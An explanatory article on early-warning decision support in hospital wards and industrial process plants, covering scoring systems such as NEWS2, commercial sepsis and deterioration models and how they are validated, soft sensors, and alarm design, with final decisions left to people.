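# Early-warning AI in hospitals and process plants, with the final decision left to people

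## What early-warning decision support is

Early-warning decision support is software that monitors a stream of measurements, estimates whether harm is likely soon, and warns a person, who decides what to do. The warning is meant to arrive while action can still change the outcome. Hospitals use the software to find ward patients who are becoming dangerously ill. Refineries, chemical works and power stations use it to find equipment that is drifting out of its safe range. Hospitals call the warning an alert, and plants call it an alarm.

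### A ward and a control room at night

A seventy-year-old woman is on a surgical ward two days after an operation. Her hospital uses the National Early Warning Score. The Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) sets out the score for Britain's National Health Service. It gives points for six measurements: breathing rate, oxygen saturation, systolic blood pressure, pulse, level of consciousness and temperature. Patients get more points the further a measurement is from normal, and 2 more if they need extra oxygen.

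At ten in the evening the woman scores 1, so her next check can wait four to six hours. At two in the morning she needs oxygen, which scores 2 points, and her breathing rate and pulse have risen enough to score 2 each. No single reading is alarming, but her total is 6, and at 5 or more a ward doctor or a nurse from the acute team should review her urgently. The ward nurse requests the review and starts checking her every hour. By three o'clock the woman is confused, which adds 3 points. Her total of 9 is above the upper threshold of 7, so a team with critical-care skills should come at once and will usually move her to a unit where staff can watch her more closely.

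A nurse can do all this on paper, but in many hospitals software now calculates the total from the electronic record or runs a more complicated model on the record's data. One widely used example is the Epic Deterioration Index, a score built into the American company Epic's records system and updated every 15 minutes.

The second scene is a refinery control room, where an operator looks after a distillation column. This tall vessel separates a liquid mixture by boiling it, so that the lighter parts leave at the top as vapour and the heavier parts collect at the bottom. A valve on the bottom outlet has stuck half shut, so liquid enters the column faster than it leaves, and the level in the base rises slowly over an hour or two. When it reaches a preset limit, a horn sounds and a line of text flashes on the operator's screen. The operator has to work out whether the level is really rising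 or the gauge is faulty, perhaps by comparing the flow into the column with the flow out, and then choose between cutting the feed and sending a colleague outside to free the valve.

In 2005 workers at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a column of this general kind while starting it up, and the explosion that followed killed 15 people and injured 170. According to *Ensuring effective decision support in a crisis*, by the control-system maker Yokogawa, BP's own investigators listed several errors, including operators' failure to act on a level alarm they had acknowledged.

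### The six steps

Both scenes follow the same chain.

| Step | On the ward | In the control room | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Vital signs, laboratory results | Level, flow, temperature, pressure | Mostly staff on the ward; instruments in the plant |
| Estimate | A risk score | The reading itself, or a model's estimate of something hard to measure | Software, or a nurse with a paper chart |
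| Compare | Score against a threshold such as 5 | Reading against an alarm limit | Software, or the same nurse |
| Warn | A message to a nurse, doctor or response team | A sound, a flashing light and a message | Software, or a telephone call |
| Assess | Examine the patient and look for a cause | Check other instruments, or send someone to look | A person |
| Act | Treat, call for help, move the patient | Move a valve, cut the feed, shut down | A person |

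The first step differs more between the two fields than the table suggests. Plant instruments report continuously, but on most wards the software gets readings only when a nurse takes and enters them. Arvelo, Shipley and colleagues (2026) point out in *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* that staff often do this late or inconsistently. A score that refreshes every 15 minutes may therefore use a blood pressure reading from four hours earlier.

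People also influence the third step, because somebody chose the threshold in advance. That choice determines how many false warnings the staff must tolerate for each real emergency they catch.

Step Change in Safety's *Human Factors* guidance divides the operator's work into detection, diagnosis, planning and action, all of which must fit within the time available. It includes detection because an alarm can sound without anyone taking it in. The HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, asks that every alarm have a defined response and that engineers set it early enough for the operator to carry out that response. By this standard, an alarm that calls for no action is a design fault. Hospital practice is looser for low NEWS scores. When the total is between 1 and 4, a nurse assesses the patient and decides whether anything needs to change. For high scores, hospital practice is as prescriptive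 as a plant's and specifies who should come, how fast, and with what skills.

The column also has two related kinds of automation, closed-loop control and trips. In closed-loop control, software adjusts the process without a person approving each step, for instance by opening the outlet valve slightly to hold the level steady. A trip automatically brings the plant to a safe state when a reading crosses a limit, for instance by shutting off the feed before the column overfills. Decision support gives a warning and leaves the action to a person. In a well-designed plant, the alarm limit lies between the normal range and the trip limit, so the operator has a chance to correct the problem before the trip acts. An ordinary ward has no equivalent of the trip, so no action follows if nobody responds to the alert.

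### Who receives the warning

Patients on a general ward are ill enough to be in hospital but do not need the constant monitoring of an intensive care unit. Nurses each look after several patients and take their vital signs at intervals. Doctors visit, and at night a few doctors may cover many patients. Serious deterioration is uncommon but not rare. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) examined 362,926 hospital stays, in which 4.6% of the patients died on a ward or went from a ward to intensive care.

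For these patients, many hospitals have a rapid response team, whose members have critical-care skills and come to the bedside when ward staff call. British hospitals usually call it a critical care outreach team, and Australian hospitals a medical emergency team. Staff often call for help in two stages. *Impact of a Rapid Response Team in Oncological Settings and Associated Outcomes* describes a cancer hospital in Lahore where ward staff first tell the doctors already treating the patient. If the patient needs more help, staff call a team of an intensive care consultant, two junior doctors, a critical care nurse and a respiratory therapist.

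An alert also competes for attention with everything else that happens on a shift. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) follows a fictional nurse through a night assembled from the experiences of real nurses. She deals with at least eight kinds of AI before morning. While she is on her way to check one patient, an alert redirects her to another who is at risk of falling.

In a plant the warning goes to a console operator (or board or panel operator), who sits in a control room and runs one section of the site from a bank of screens. The screens connect to a distributed control system, a network of small computers around the plant. Each computer takes readings from nearby instruments, compares them with the values the operator has set, and adjusts valves and heaters to close the gap. A large refinery may have several thousand connections between these computers and its equipment.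 Most minute-by-minute control is therefore already automatic. The console operator sets targets, takes the unit through start-ups and shutdowns, and steps in when something goes wrong.

Field operators work outside among the pipes. Their job and the console operator's were once the same. Control Global's *The Evolution of the Process Control Engineer* recounts how operators shared duties inside and out until the controls became so complex that it was cheaper to keep one person at the panel. Companies then moved the panels into central control rooms, partly so that people coming and going would not distract console operators, according to *Effective Control Center Design for a Better Operating Environment* (1999). The HSE warns that communication often suffers as a result, and that operators can lose their hands-on picture of the plant. This matters for the fifth step of the chain. A nurse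 who doubts an alert can walk over and look at the patient, but a console operator who doubts an alarm has to rely on instruments, one of which may be faulty, unless a field operator is free to go and check the column.

### Measuring how good the warnings are

Five measures recur in the literature. Edelson and colleagues calculated all five for six hospital scores, testing how well each score predicted death on the ward or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. The figures below are their results for the original version of NEWS with a threshold of 5.

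- Sensitivity is the share of real events that the system flags. Of every 100 readings that came within a day of a deterioration, NEWS flagged about 52.
- Specificity is the share of non-events that it correctly leaves alone, which here was between 94 and 95 in every 100.
- Positive predictive value is the share of warnings that turn out to be right, and fewer than 10 in every 100 were.
- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the system ranks a random event case above a random non-event case. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect; NEWS reached 0.83.
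- Lead time is the time between the warning and the event, and its median was 31 hours.

Moving the threshold changes all of these measures except the AUROC. At a threshold of 7, the share of warnings that were right doubled to 19%, but sensitivity fell to about 32% and the median lead time fell to 8 hours. The AUROC covers all possible thresholds, so a nurse can't use it to estimate how many false alerts to expect on a shift.

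Detection rates also depend on what the researchers count, so a vendor could correctly quote either of two figures for NEWS at a threshold of 5. It caught half the deteriorations when judged reading by reading and 84% when judged by whole hospital stays, but by the second measure it also flagged nearly a third of all patients at some point.

Lead time needs the most care of the five. It ranged from 4 to 110 hours for the middle half of patients, and a warning more than four days ahead may only identify a patient who was already frail. Edelson and colleagues say nobody knows the ideal lead time, though earlier work suggests that patients may do better if they reach intensive care within four to six hours of meeting the criteria. In a plant, the useful lead time is easier to state because engineers can estimate how long the column takes to fill.

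### From paper charts and light bulbs to learned models

Ward scores grew out of research in the 1990s which found that abnormal vital signs often came before a collapse. At the start of that decade, Liverpool Hospital in Sydney designed an early medical emergency team that staff could call when a vital sign fell outside set limits. In 1997 a British group proposed the first score that added up weighted points from several signs. Hospitals copied the idea and altered it, so staff who moved between hospitals could find that the same patient would score differently. The Royal College of Physicians judged this potentially dangerous and considered a common score more important than the best possible one. It launched NEWS as the standard in 2012 and revised it as NEWS2 in 2017.

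Electronic records then made it practical to fit statistical models to thousands of past patients, instead of using points that experts had agreed on. A review by Linnen and colleagues, summarised in *MultiCardioNet*, covered six studies and found a mean AUROC of 0.80 for statistical models, against 0.73 for points-based scores. Staff using the models had to assess about five patients to find one who was deteriorating, compared with about seven using the older scores.

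However, a particular product may do worse than the average. In the comparison by Edelson and colleagues, eCART, a machine-learning model, scored best, with an AUROC of 0.895. But NEWS, a free paper chart, did better at matched thresholds than the other two commercial AI scores, the Epic Deterioration Index and the Rothman Index. Some of the researchers have ties to AgileMD, the company that sells eCART, which is a reason for caution about eCART's first place but less reason to doubt NEWS's result.

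Plants came to the same point from the opposite direction, with too few alarms at first and then too many. Before the 1990s, according to Hollifield's *The Evolution of Alarm Management* (2021), an operator's alarms were essentially a box of light bulbs on the control-room wall. Each bulb took up space and needed its own wiring, so engineers needed a reason to add one. Distributed control systems, which arrived in the mid-1970s and spread over the following decades, removed that restraint. An engineer could now create an alarm by changing a computer setting, as Control Global's *How to succeed at alarm management* explains, and alarms multiplied until they could overwhelm operators. Plants also adopted statistical models. Some look for unusual combinations of readings that are each within limits. Others, known as soft sensors, use easily measured temperatures and flows to estimate a quantity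 that is hard to measure, such as a product's purity.

### The question in dispute

Throughout this history, the last two steps of the chain have stayed with people, as the rules specify. The Royal College of Physicians calls its score an aid to clinical assessment and no substitute for competent judgement, and it tells staff to escalate whenever they are worried, whatever the score. There is some evidence that their worry is informative. Arvelo and colleagues trained a model on 1.5 million pager messages between clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. The model was worse than the Epic index at predicting deterioration within 12 hours (an AUROC of 0.72 against 0.77), but the two together reached 0.80, which suggests that clinicians were writing to each other about things the structured record did not yet contain. The same result can also support the case against leaving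 these steps to people, since a model was using the clinicians' worry to make its predictions.

Some hospitals have already handed part of the fifth step to software. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, reports on a study by Nahass and colleagues of an AI alert that called the rapid response team without waiting for a nurse or doctor to decide that the patient needed it. The team went out more often and fewer inpatients died, though this association cannot show that the automatic calls caused the drop in deaths. The clinicians who arrived still chose the treatment. Both fields have long taken for granted that a person makes the final decision, and the study raises the question of whether that should continue as software gets better at the first four steps.

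## How hospital systems turn patient records into warnings

### A score added up by hand

The National Early Warning Score 2 can be calculated without a computer, and anyone can follow every step from the readings to the warning. For example, at six in the evening a nurse takes the observations of a 66-year-old man admitted with pneumonia the day before, and looks up each one in the Royal College of Physicians' table.

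| Measurement | His reading | Band in the table | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate | 22 a minute | 21–24 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation | 94% | 94–95% | 1 |
| Extra oxygen | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 104 mmHg | 101–110 | 1 |
| Pulse | 96 a minute | 91–110 | 1 |
| Consciousness | Alert | Alert | 0 |
| Temperature | 38.4°C | 38.1–39.0 | 1 |
| **Total** | | | **8** |

A total of 8 calls for an emergency response, although none of his readings is extreme enough to score the maximum of 3 points, so a rule based on a single extreme value would have missed him. Because he has an infection, a total of 5 or more should also prompt staff to consider sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs.

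The working party that designed the score compared the points in existing systems and adjusted them according to its members' clinical opinion. It left out age. Older patients are at higher risk, but the group was not convinced that this justified a fixed number of extra points, because age is not always a good guide to frailty.

The 2017 revision, NEWS2, addressed misleading scores in one group of patients. Some people with chronic lung disease retain carbon dioxide, and too much oxygen is dangerous for them, so doctors aim for an oxygen saturation of 88–92% instead of the usual 96% or more. On the original chart, such a patient could score 3 for low saturation and 2 for receiving extra oxygen, reaching the threshold of 5 while within the target range. NEWS2 has a second saturation scale for these patients, which gives no points within the target range and adds points if oxygen treatment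 pushes saturation too high.

Other long-standing abnormalities still cause unnecessary alerts. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* (Joshi, Wood and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient whose breathing rate is always high and who triggers repeated alerts without getting worse. The total score depends only on the latest readings, so a pulse of 115 scores 2 whether it has been steady for a week or has risen from 80 since lunchtime.

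### What a learned model adds

A learned model also turns readings into a number, but a computer sets the weights by fitting them to the records of past patients. The Epic Deterioration Index is a fairly simple example. Its inputs are vital signs, laboratory results, nursing assessments and age, and its method is ordinal logistic regression. The software multiplies each input x by a weight b and adds up the results:

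s = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃ + …

"Ordinal" means that the possible outcomes have an order of severity, for instance staying on the ward, going to intensive care, and dying. Each level k has its own cut-off c, and the model converts the sum into a probability:

probability of level k or worse = 1 / (1 + e^−(s − cₖ))

In an invented example, the man with pneumonia has a sum 3 below the cut-off for intensive care, which the formula converts to a probability of about 5%. If a poor kidney result then adds 1 to his sum, the probability rises to about 12%. NEWS2 does not include the kidney result.

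Epic presents the index on a scale from 0 to 100, which is easy to mistake for a percentage risk. Arvelo and colleagues tested a threshold of 60 at Vanderbilt, and patients deteriorated within 24 hours after only about 8% of the readings at or above it.

More complicated models can weigh the same reading differently in different patients. eCART uses gradient-boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees that sort patients by questions such as whether the pulse is above 110. The software fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. A fast pulse can then add more risk when blood pressure is low than when it is normal.

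A more complex method does not guarantee a better score. Joshi and colleagues, who work for a hospital trust in Wigan, England, first tried logistic regression and two tree-based methods, all of which did worse than NEWS2. They had more success with a Cox model, a statistical method that estimates the risk of an event from moment to moment. They also added the highest and lowest value of each vital sign over the past 12 hours and how much it had changed, which NEWS2 does not include.

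### What to predict, and how far ahead

Before fitting a model, designers have to decide what counts as deterioration. Edelson and colleagues counted deaths on the ward and direct transfers to intensive care. Arvelo and colleagues counted calls to the rapid response team, unplanned transfers and cardiac arrests. Their combined model, which used both pager messages and the Epic index, performed very differently across these outcomes, with an AUROC of 0.985 for cardiac arrests in the next six hours, 0.843 for transfers and 0.706 for rapid response calls. Unlike cardiac arrests, which are physical events, transfers and calls also depend on what a doctor or nurse decides, and a transfer may depend on whether a bed is free.

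Physicians can label events more carefully by reading the notes. *Treatment Recommendations for Clinical Deterioration on the Wards* (Pulick, Carey and colleagues, 2026) used 3,995 hospital stays in which eCART had given a high score. Reviewers found real deterioration in 2,480 of them and judged the rest to be false alarms, such as a pulse that rose because the patient got out of bed. This kind of review is too slow for the hundreds of thousands of stays in a typical training set.

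Sepsis is especially hard to label because no single test identifies it. Researchers usually apply a rule called Sepsis-3, which requires signs of organ damage and a suspected infection. In practice, "suspected" means a doctor ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody noticed therefore does not count as a case, and a model's warning about that patient does not count as correct.

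The rule also dates the onset of sepsis late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a study in which 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they wanted to start antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. A model that warns three hours before the patient meets that definition could still be four hours late by their standard.

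Designers must also choose a time window, which sets how soon a deterioration must follow a warning for the warning to count as correct. In the Vanderbilt data, 1% of high Epic readings were followed by a deterioration within 6 hours, and 8% within 24 hours. The model and threshold were the same, but the longer window allowed more time for a deterioration to occur. Joshi and colleagues tried to build clinical usefulness into their scoring rule. They counted a deterioration as missed if the model gave no warning in the 12 hours before it. The rule gave credit for warnings 12 to 24 hours ahead but did not penalize the model for lacking them. They chose 12 hours because British guidance requires staff to check even the most stable inpatients that often.

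### Which data to use, and what to do about gaps

Some information in a stored record did not exist while the patient was on the ward. In Wigan, for example, coders assign the final diagnoses after discharge. A model that used those codes might do well on old records but poorly on current patients, who don't have them yet, so Joshi and colleagues left the codes out.

Records also have gaps. Software usually fills them by carrying the last value forward until a new one arrives. For patients who had never had a particular test, Pulick and colleagues used the median from their training patients. In Wigan, 92% of the values were missing for BNP, a blood test for strain on the heart. Joshi and colleagues filled in a normal result, reasoning that doctors had not ordered the test because they saw no need for it. They also refitted the model without BNP, and its performance barely changed.

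Another approach is to flag each filled-in value, as Pulick and colleagues tried in some of their models. The model can then find patterns in what tests are missing. Like the BNP assumption, this uses doctors' decisions as evidence about the patient, and it can lead to serious errors.

### When the record contains the clinicians' suspicions

When a doctor orders a blood culture, the order appears in the patient's record long before the laboratory has found any bacteria. The order is a good predictor of sepsis because the doctor already suspected a serious infection. A model that uses it can therefore predict sepsis correctly without giving the doctor any new information. Researchers call this label leakage because the model's inputs already contain part of the answer it is meant to predict.

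Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured the effect in the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model. Hundreds of American hospitals had installed this model, which is a separate product from the Deterioration Index. It was a logistic regression that produced a score from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes, and its inputs included antibiotics. The University of Michigan's hospital sent an alert at a score of 6 or more.

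The researchers analyzed 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan between 2018 and 2020, 3,766 of them involving sepsis. For each stay, they found the highest score the model had given before a cutoff time, then checked how well those scores separated patients with sepsis from the rest. They repeated the calculation with earlier cutoffs. The earliest was the first sign that clinicians were already acting, which could be an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood in severe illness.

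| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians placed at least one of the four orders before the patient met the sepsis criteria. The model was barely better than chance when only its scores from before a blood culture order were counted, with an AUROC of 0.53. That cut-off lowered the AUROC the most. Counting only the scores from before the first order for fluids hardly changed it, leaving it at 0.61.

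Leakage may not explain the whole drop. An earlier cut-off also leaves the model with less data, and half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours of admission. The orders are also an imperfect sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, because American quality rules encourage hospitals to test and treat early. But whatever the reason, the score did not work in the period before anyone had acted, which is the only time a warning is useful.

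Designers limit leakage in several ways. Pulick and colleagues excluded all treatments from their inputs. Arvelo and colleagues deleted every pager message from the three hours before a deterioration, so that their model could not simply learn to recognise a call for help.

They did keep the earlier messages, because a clinician's worry can be worth passing on. CONCERN, a system developed at Columbia University, goes further and makes predictions from the way nurses chart. The value of a warning based on clinicians' worry depends on who receives it. An alert that repeats a doctor's suspicion to the same doctor is useless, but a rapid response team elsewhere in the building may not know that a ward nurse is worried.

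### Checking a model at another hospital

A model nearly always does well on the patients used to build it, so researchers test it on others. The Wigan team trained its model on admissions up to July 2024 and tested it on patients who arrived from November 2024. At its highest alert level, 60% of the model's warnings were right, compared with 16% for NEWS2 at a threshold of 7. Some of that gain probably comes from a stricter threshold, because the team set the top alert at a score of 80, and in earlier data a score of 20 had performed about as well as NEWS2 at 7.

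Testing a model on later patients at the same hospital is less demanding than testing it at a new hospital, where staff order different tests and treat different people. Pulick and colleagues trained their models on three health systems and tested them on a fourth. A hospital can also run a model silently, producing live scores that no clinician sees. Unlike a test on stored records, this shows whether the data arrive in time. *Translating machine learning innovations into clinical practice*, an editorial from October 2026, notes that most papers in the collection it introduces did not get as far as this kind of testing.

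Other tests compare competing products. The 2024 comparison by Edelson and colleagues, in which eCART came first, used data from seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system between 2019 and 2023. The researchers compared the six scores at the same moments and repeatedly picked one random moment from each stay, so that patients with long stays would not dominate the result.

| Score | Type | AUROC |
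|---|---|---|
| eCART | Gradient-boosted trees | 0.895 |
| NEWS2 | Points | 0.831 |
| NEWS | Points | 0.829 |
| Rothman Index | Commercial AI score | 0.828 |
| Epic Deterioration Index | Ordinal logistic regression | 0.808 |
| Modified Early Warning Score | Points | 0.757 |

The apparently small gap between eCART and NEWS had a large practical effect. With thresholds matched to a NEWS score of 5, eCART would have caught 66 fewer deteriorations than NEWS over the whole period, while flagging 41,540 fewer patients. The Epic index did worst on this measure, and only 6% of its warnings were right, against 17% for eCART. The study design may have favoured eCART and the points-based scores, because the researchers calculated those from stored records, whereas the hospitals' systems had produced the Epic and Rothman scores live, with whatever data had arrived by then.

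The index performed about as well at Yale as it has elsewhere. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled seven studies and found an AUROC of 0.79, almost the same as the 0.80 from Epic's own tests. For its first sepsis model, Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the pooled figure from outside studies was 0.65, and results in one group of nine hospitals ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that the model caught about 15% of sepsis cases in two county emergency departments in Texas, with a median lead time of zero minutes.

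### The second Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model in November 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees trained on the Sepsis-3 definition, and hospitals can retune it on their own past patients. Its inputs still include medication records, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, so leakage is still possible.

The largest test so far suggests that Epic has reduced the problem. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems, each of which had retuned the model. Version 2's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1 on the same patients. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture,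 version 2's AUROC dropped slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. In the cases it caught, the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians acted, depending on the hospital.

These results leave out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, who made up between 10% and 30% of all sepsis cases. The researchers excluded them because Epic advises hospitals to ignore first-hour scores when no blood count is available, as the scores are unreliable without one. The right threshold also varied between hospitals. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan would have needed a threshold of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta one of 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts.

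As of August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, according to Epic. More than 100 organisations were still using version 1.

Even version 2's measured performance depends on the evaluation method. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran it silently and without local tuning on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. They first used the common method of giving each patient a single score, which was the highest in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and the highest of the whole stay for the others. This method gave an AUROC of 0.86.

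They then judged the scores hour by hour, checking each time whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The AUROC fell to 0.62, and the number of false alerts for every true one rose from 6 to 24. The first method had overstated the model's performance in two ways. It ignored false alerts that patients with sepsis had set off earlier in their stay. And patients without sepsis had a median stay of under five hours, which left little time for a false alert.

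Wong and colleagues also judged individual scores, and found AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.85 with a 12-hour window. Local tuning may explain part of the difference. Another likely reason is that Tuttle and colleagues calculated accuracy separately for each hour after admission and averaged the results. Most sepsis appears early, so a model can gain accuracy by giving higher scores to new arrivals, and calculating accuracy hour by hour removes that gain. The hour-by-hour figures are probably more useful to a nurse who has to respond to each alert as it comes.

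### When a warning prevents the event

Once a hospital starts to act on a model's warnings, its records become a less reliable guide to the model's accuracy. Suppose a model flags 100 patients out of 1,000, and without any warning, 30 of the flagged patients and 20 of the others would deteriorate. The model's positive predictive value is 30%, and its sensitivity is 30 out of 50, or 60%. If staff treat the flagged patients and prevent 15 of them from deteriorating, the records show only 15 deteriorations among the flagged patients and 20 among the rest. The positive predictive value then appears to be 15% and the sensitivity 43%, even though the model is as good as before, because the records don't count the deteriorations that staff prevented.

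Retraining the software on these records would make it slower to warn about patients like the 15 whom staff saved. Those 15 now appear in the records as people with alarming readings who came to no harm, so the retrained software would give those readings less weight.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this effect. When warnings raised the share of patients receiving treatment by 16 percentage points, the apparent positive predictive value was about 65% below its true value. They correct for this by estimating how many events the treatment prevented and adding them back, which in the example above restores the 15 patients to the count. The method needs a good estimate of how well the treatment works, and so far it handles only one prediction per patient. A hospital could instead hide the scores for a random group of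 patients to get data unaffected by the warnings, but this becomes hard to defend once staff rely on them.

A fall in accuracy can therefore be a good sign. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves for a simplified case that a model's AUROC must fall if doctors begin treating high-risk patients and the treatment helps everyone who gets it. The paper also shows how a harmful model can stay accurate. In its example, a hospital gives radiotherapy only to the cancer patients whom a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours would have responded best, but they no longer get radiotherapy and die early, as the model predicted.

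Sepsis models in use can also look more accurate than they are. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and start antibiotics, which both count toward classifying the patient as a sepsis case under the Sepsis-3 rule. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results for version 2. They found no significant change in sepsis rates after hospitals switched to it, which is somewhat reassuring, but those hospitals were already sending alerts from version 1.

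## How plants turn process measurements into warnings

A refinery can check its estimates more easily than a hospital can check a sepsis model. A chemist can measure how much butane is left in a sample of product, and the result does not depend on whether anyone acted on a warning. But the result may reach the control room hours after an operator drew the sample, and the column keeps running in the meantime.

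### Estimating what no instrument measures

A debutaniser is a distillation column that separates butane from heavier liquids such as pentane. The butane should leave at the top, and any left in the liquid at the bottom spoils that product. An online analyser can measure this leftover butane, but it is expensive to buy and maintain, and its results are also delayed. Thermometers, pressure gauges and flow meters are cheap and give readings every few seconds. The column's soft sensor is a formula that estimates the leftover butane from those readings.

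The formula works because the boiling temperature of a mixture depends on what is in it. Butane boils at a lower temperature than pentane, so a cooler tray (a plate inside the column where liquid and vapour mix) means more butane in the liquid. Higher pressure raises boiling points, so the same temperature at a higher pressure also means more butane. The third input is reflux, the condensed liquid that flows back into the top of the column. At a given tray temperature, more reflux means a sharper separation and less butane at the bottom.

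With invented numbers, the formula might be:

butane (%) = 1.5 − 0.20 × (T − 110) + 0.90 × (P − 10) − 0.03 × (R − 40)

T is the tray temperature in °C, P the pressure in bar and R the reflux in cubic metres an hour. At the normal values of 110, 10 and 40, the column leaves 1.5% butane. If the temperature falls to 108, the pressure rises to 10.2 and the reflux rises to 44, the temperature term adds 0.40, the pressure term adds 0.18 and the reflux term subtracts 0.12, which gives an estimate of 1.96%. If customers accept no more than 2%, the operator can turn up the heat without waiting for the laboratory.

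Engineers find the coefficients by regression, matching past laboratory results to the readings at the time of each sample. Real soft sensors usually have more inputs. The debutaniser dataset that *Slack More, Predict Better* (2026) uses as a benchmark has seven, including four temperatures, the top pressure and the reflux flow.

Each new laboratory result then corrects the estimate. Suppose the eight o'clock sample contains 2.3% butane, but the formula gave 2.0% for that time. Plants usually leave the coefficients alone and shift the constant. Adding the full 0.3 would carry any laboratory error into every later estimate, so the software might add half of it, raising the constant from 1.5 to 1.65.

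Torgashov and Skogestad (2019), in *The use of first principles model for evaluation of adaptive soft sensor*, updated all the coefficients instead. Their soft sensor estimated how much propane and propylene was contaminating a butane product, using three pressures and three temperatures from a pair of refinery columns. Whenever a new laboratory result arrived, the software dropped the oldest one and refitted the formula.

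Torgashov and Skogestad had only 70 samples, and ordinary regression gave two of the pressure coefficients the wrong sign. One reason is that operators seldom change the pressure, so the records contain little information about its effect. To fix this, the researchers built a detailed physical simulation of the columns and allowed each coefficient to differ from the simulated value by at most 50%. The typical error fell from 0.53 to 0.45 percentage points. Contaminants normally made up about 2.6% of the product, so the improved estimate was still typically off by about a sixth of that amount.

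### How the estimates go wrong

Instruments can drift out of calibration. If the thermometer in the invented example starts to read one degree high, the formula underestimates the butane content by 0.2 percentage points. The reading is still within its normal range, so no alarm sounds, and an operator who trusts the estimate may turn the heat down and make the product worse. The error stays hidden until the next laboratory result.

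A new feedstock can also make the formula inaccurate, even when every instrument works properly. Refinery columns separate mixtures of many substances, and different mixtures can boil at the same temperature. Torgashov and Skogestad show mathematically that when the feed varies in ways nobody measures, the temperatures are not enough to determine the product's composition. A soft sensor can still estimate the composition, but only as long as the feed resembles the feed in its training data. Dirt building up in the column's heater has a similar effect, because it changes how the column behaves.

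The third weakness is that the estimate can be unreliable outside the training range. A linear formula gives an answer for any set of readings, including those from conditions it was never fitted to, such as a start-up or a half-empty column. A developing fault tends to push the plant into conditions that are rare in its records, so the estimate can be least reliable when the operator needs a warning.

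Field staff often know about such changes before they appear in the data. Staff may record a new ore or a replaced instrument in the shift log, but the formula has no input for that. Zong, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation*, used a language model to read the logs. At the start of each new operating period, the model identifies which of five kinds of mismatch is likely, such as a fixed offset in an instrument or a hidden change in the feed, and gives a confidence level. Separate statistical software turns this output into a limited correction, revises the correction as laboratory results come in, and returns to the original estimate when the evidence is weak.

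In tests on a mineral-processing plant and a simulated penicillin fermentation, this method cut the average error by more than 20% in the main cases where conditions had changed. It needs usable logs and assumes that conditions stay fairly steady within each period.

### A limit on a single reading

The simplest warning goes off when a reading or an estimate crosses a fixed limit. Most readings fluctuate slightly, so a reading near the limit can cross it repeatedly. If the alarm on a column's level is set at 80% and the reading wobbles between 79.5% and 80.5%, the alarm starts and stops every few seconds, which engineers call chattering.

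The remedy is a deadband. As EEMUA, a British-based association of companies that use industrial equipment, defines it, the alarm starts at one level and clears at a different one. For a high limit L and a deadband h, the rule is:

alarm on when the reading reaches L; alarm off when it falls below L − h

With a limit of 80% and a deadband of 2%, the alarm sounds once and stays on until the level drops below 78%. The right deadband depends on how much the signal fluctuates. exida's *Why should I use an alarm deadband* lists recommended starting values, including 5% for flows and 1% for temperatures.

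In an example from the ISA, an international society of automation engineers, the noise on a pressure reading is just under 2%, and the best deadband is 2%. A 1% deadband would be narrower than the noise, so the alarm would probably chatter. A 10% deadband would be as wide as the gap between normal pressure and the limit, and the alarm would stay on long after the problem was over.

### Readings that are abnormal only in combination

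Suppose two thermometers sit on neighbouring trays of a column. To compare them, an engineer standardises each reading by subtracting the thermometer's normal average and dividing by its standard deviation, the usual size of its fluctuations. An average reading then becomes zero, and a common alarm limit is ±3, which readings exceed about 3 times in 1,000 during normal operation.

The two temperatures have a correlation of 0.95, so they nearly always rise and fall together. Now one reads +1.5 and the other −1.5. Neither is near its limit, but the gap between them is 3. In normal operation, the gap has a standard deviation of only about 0.32. A gap more than nine times that size means something is wrong. One thermometer may have failed, or liquid may not be flowing properly from one tray to the next.

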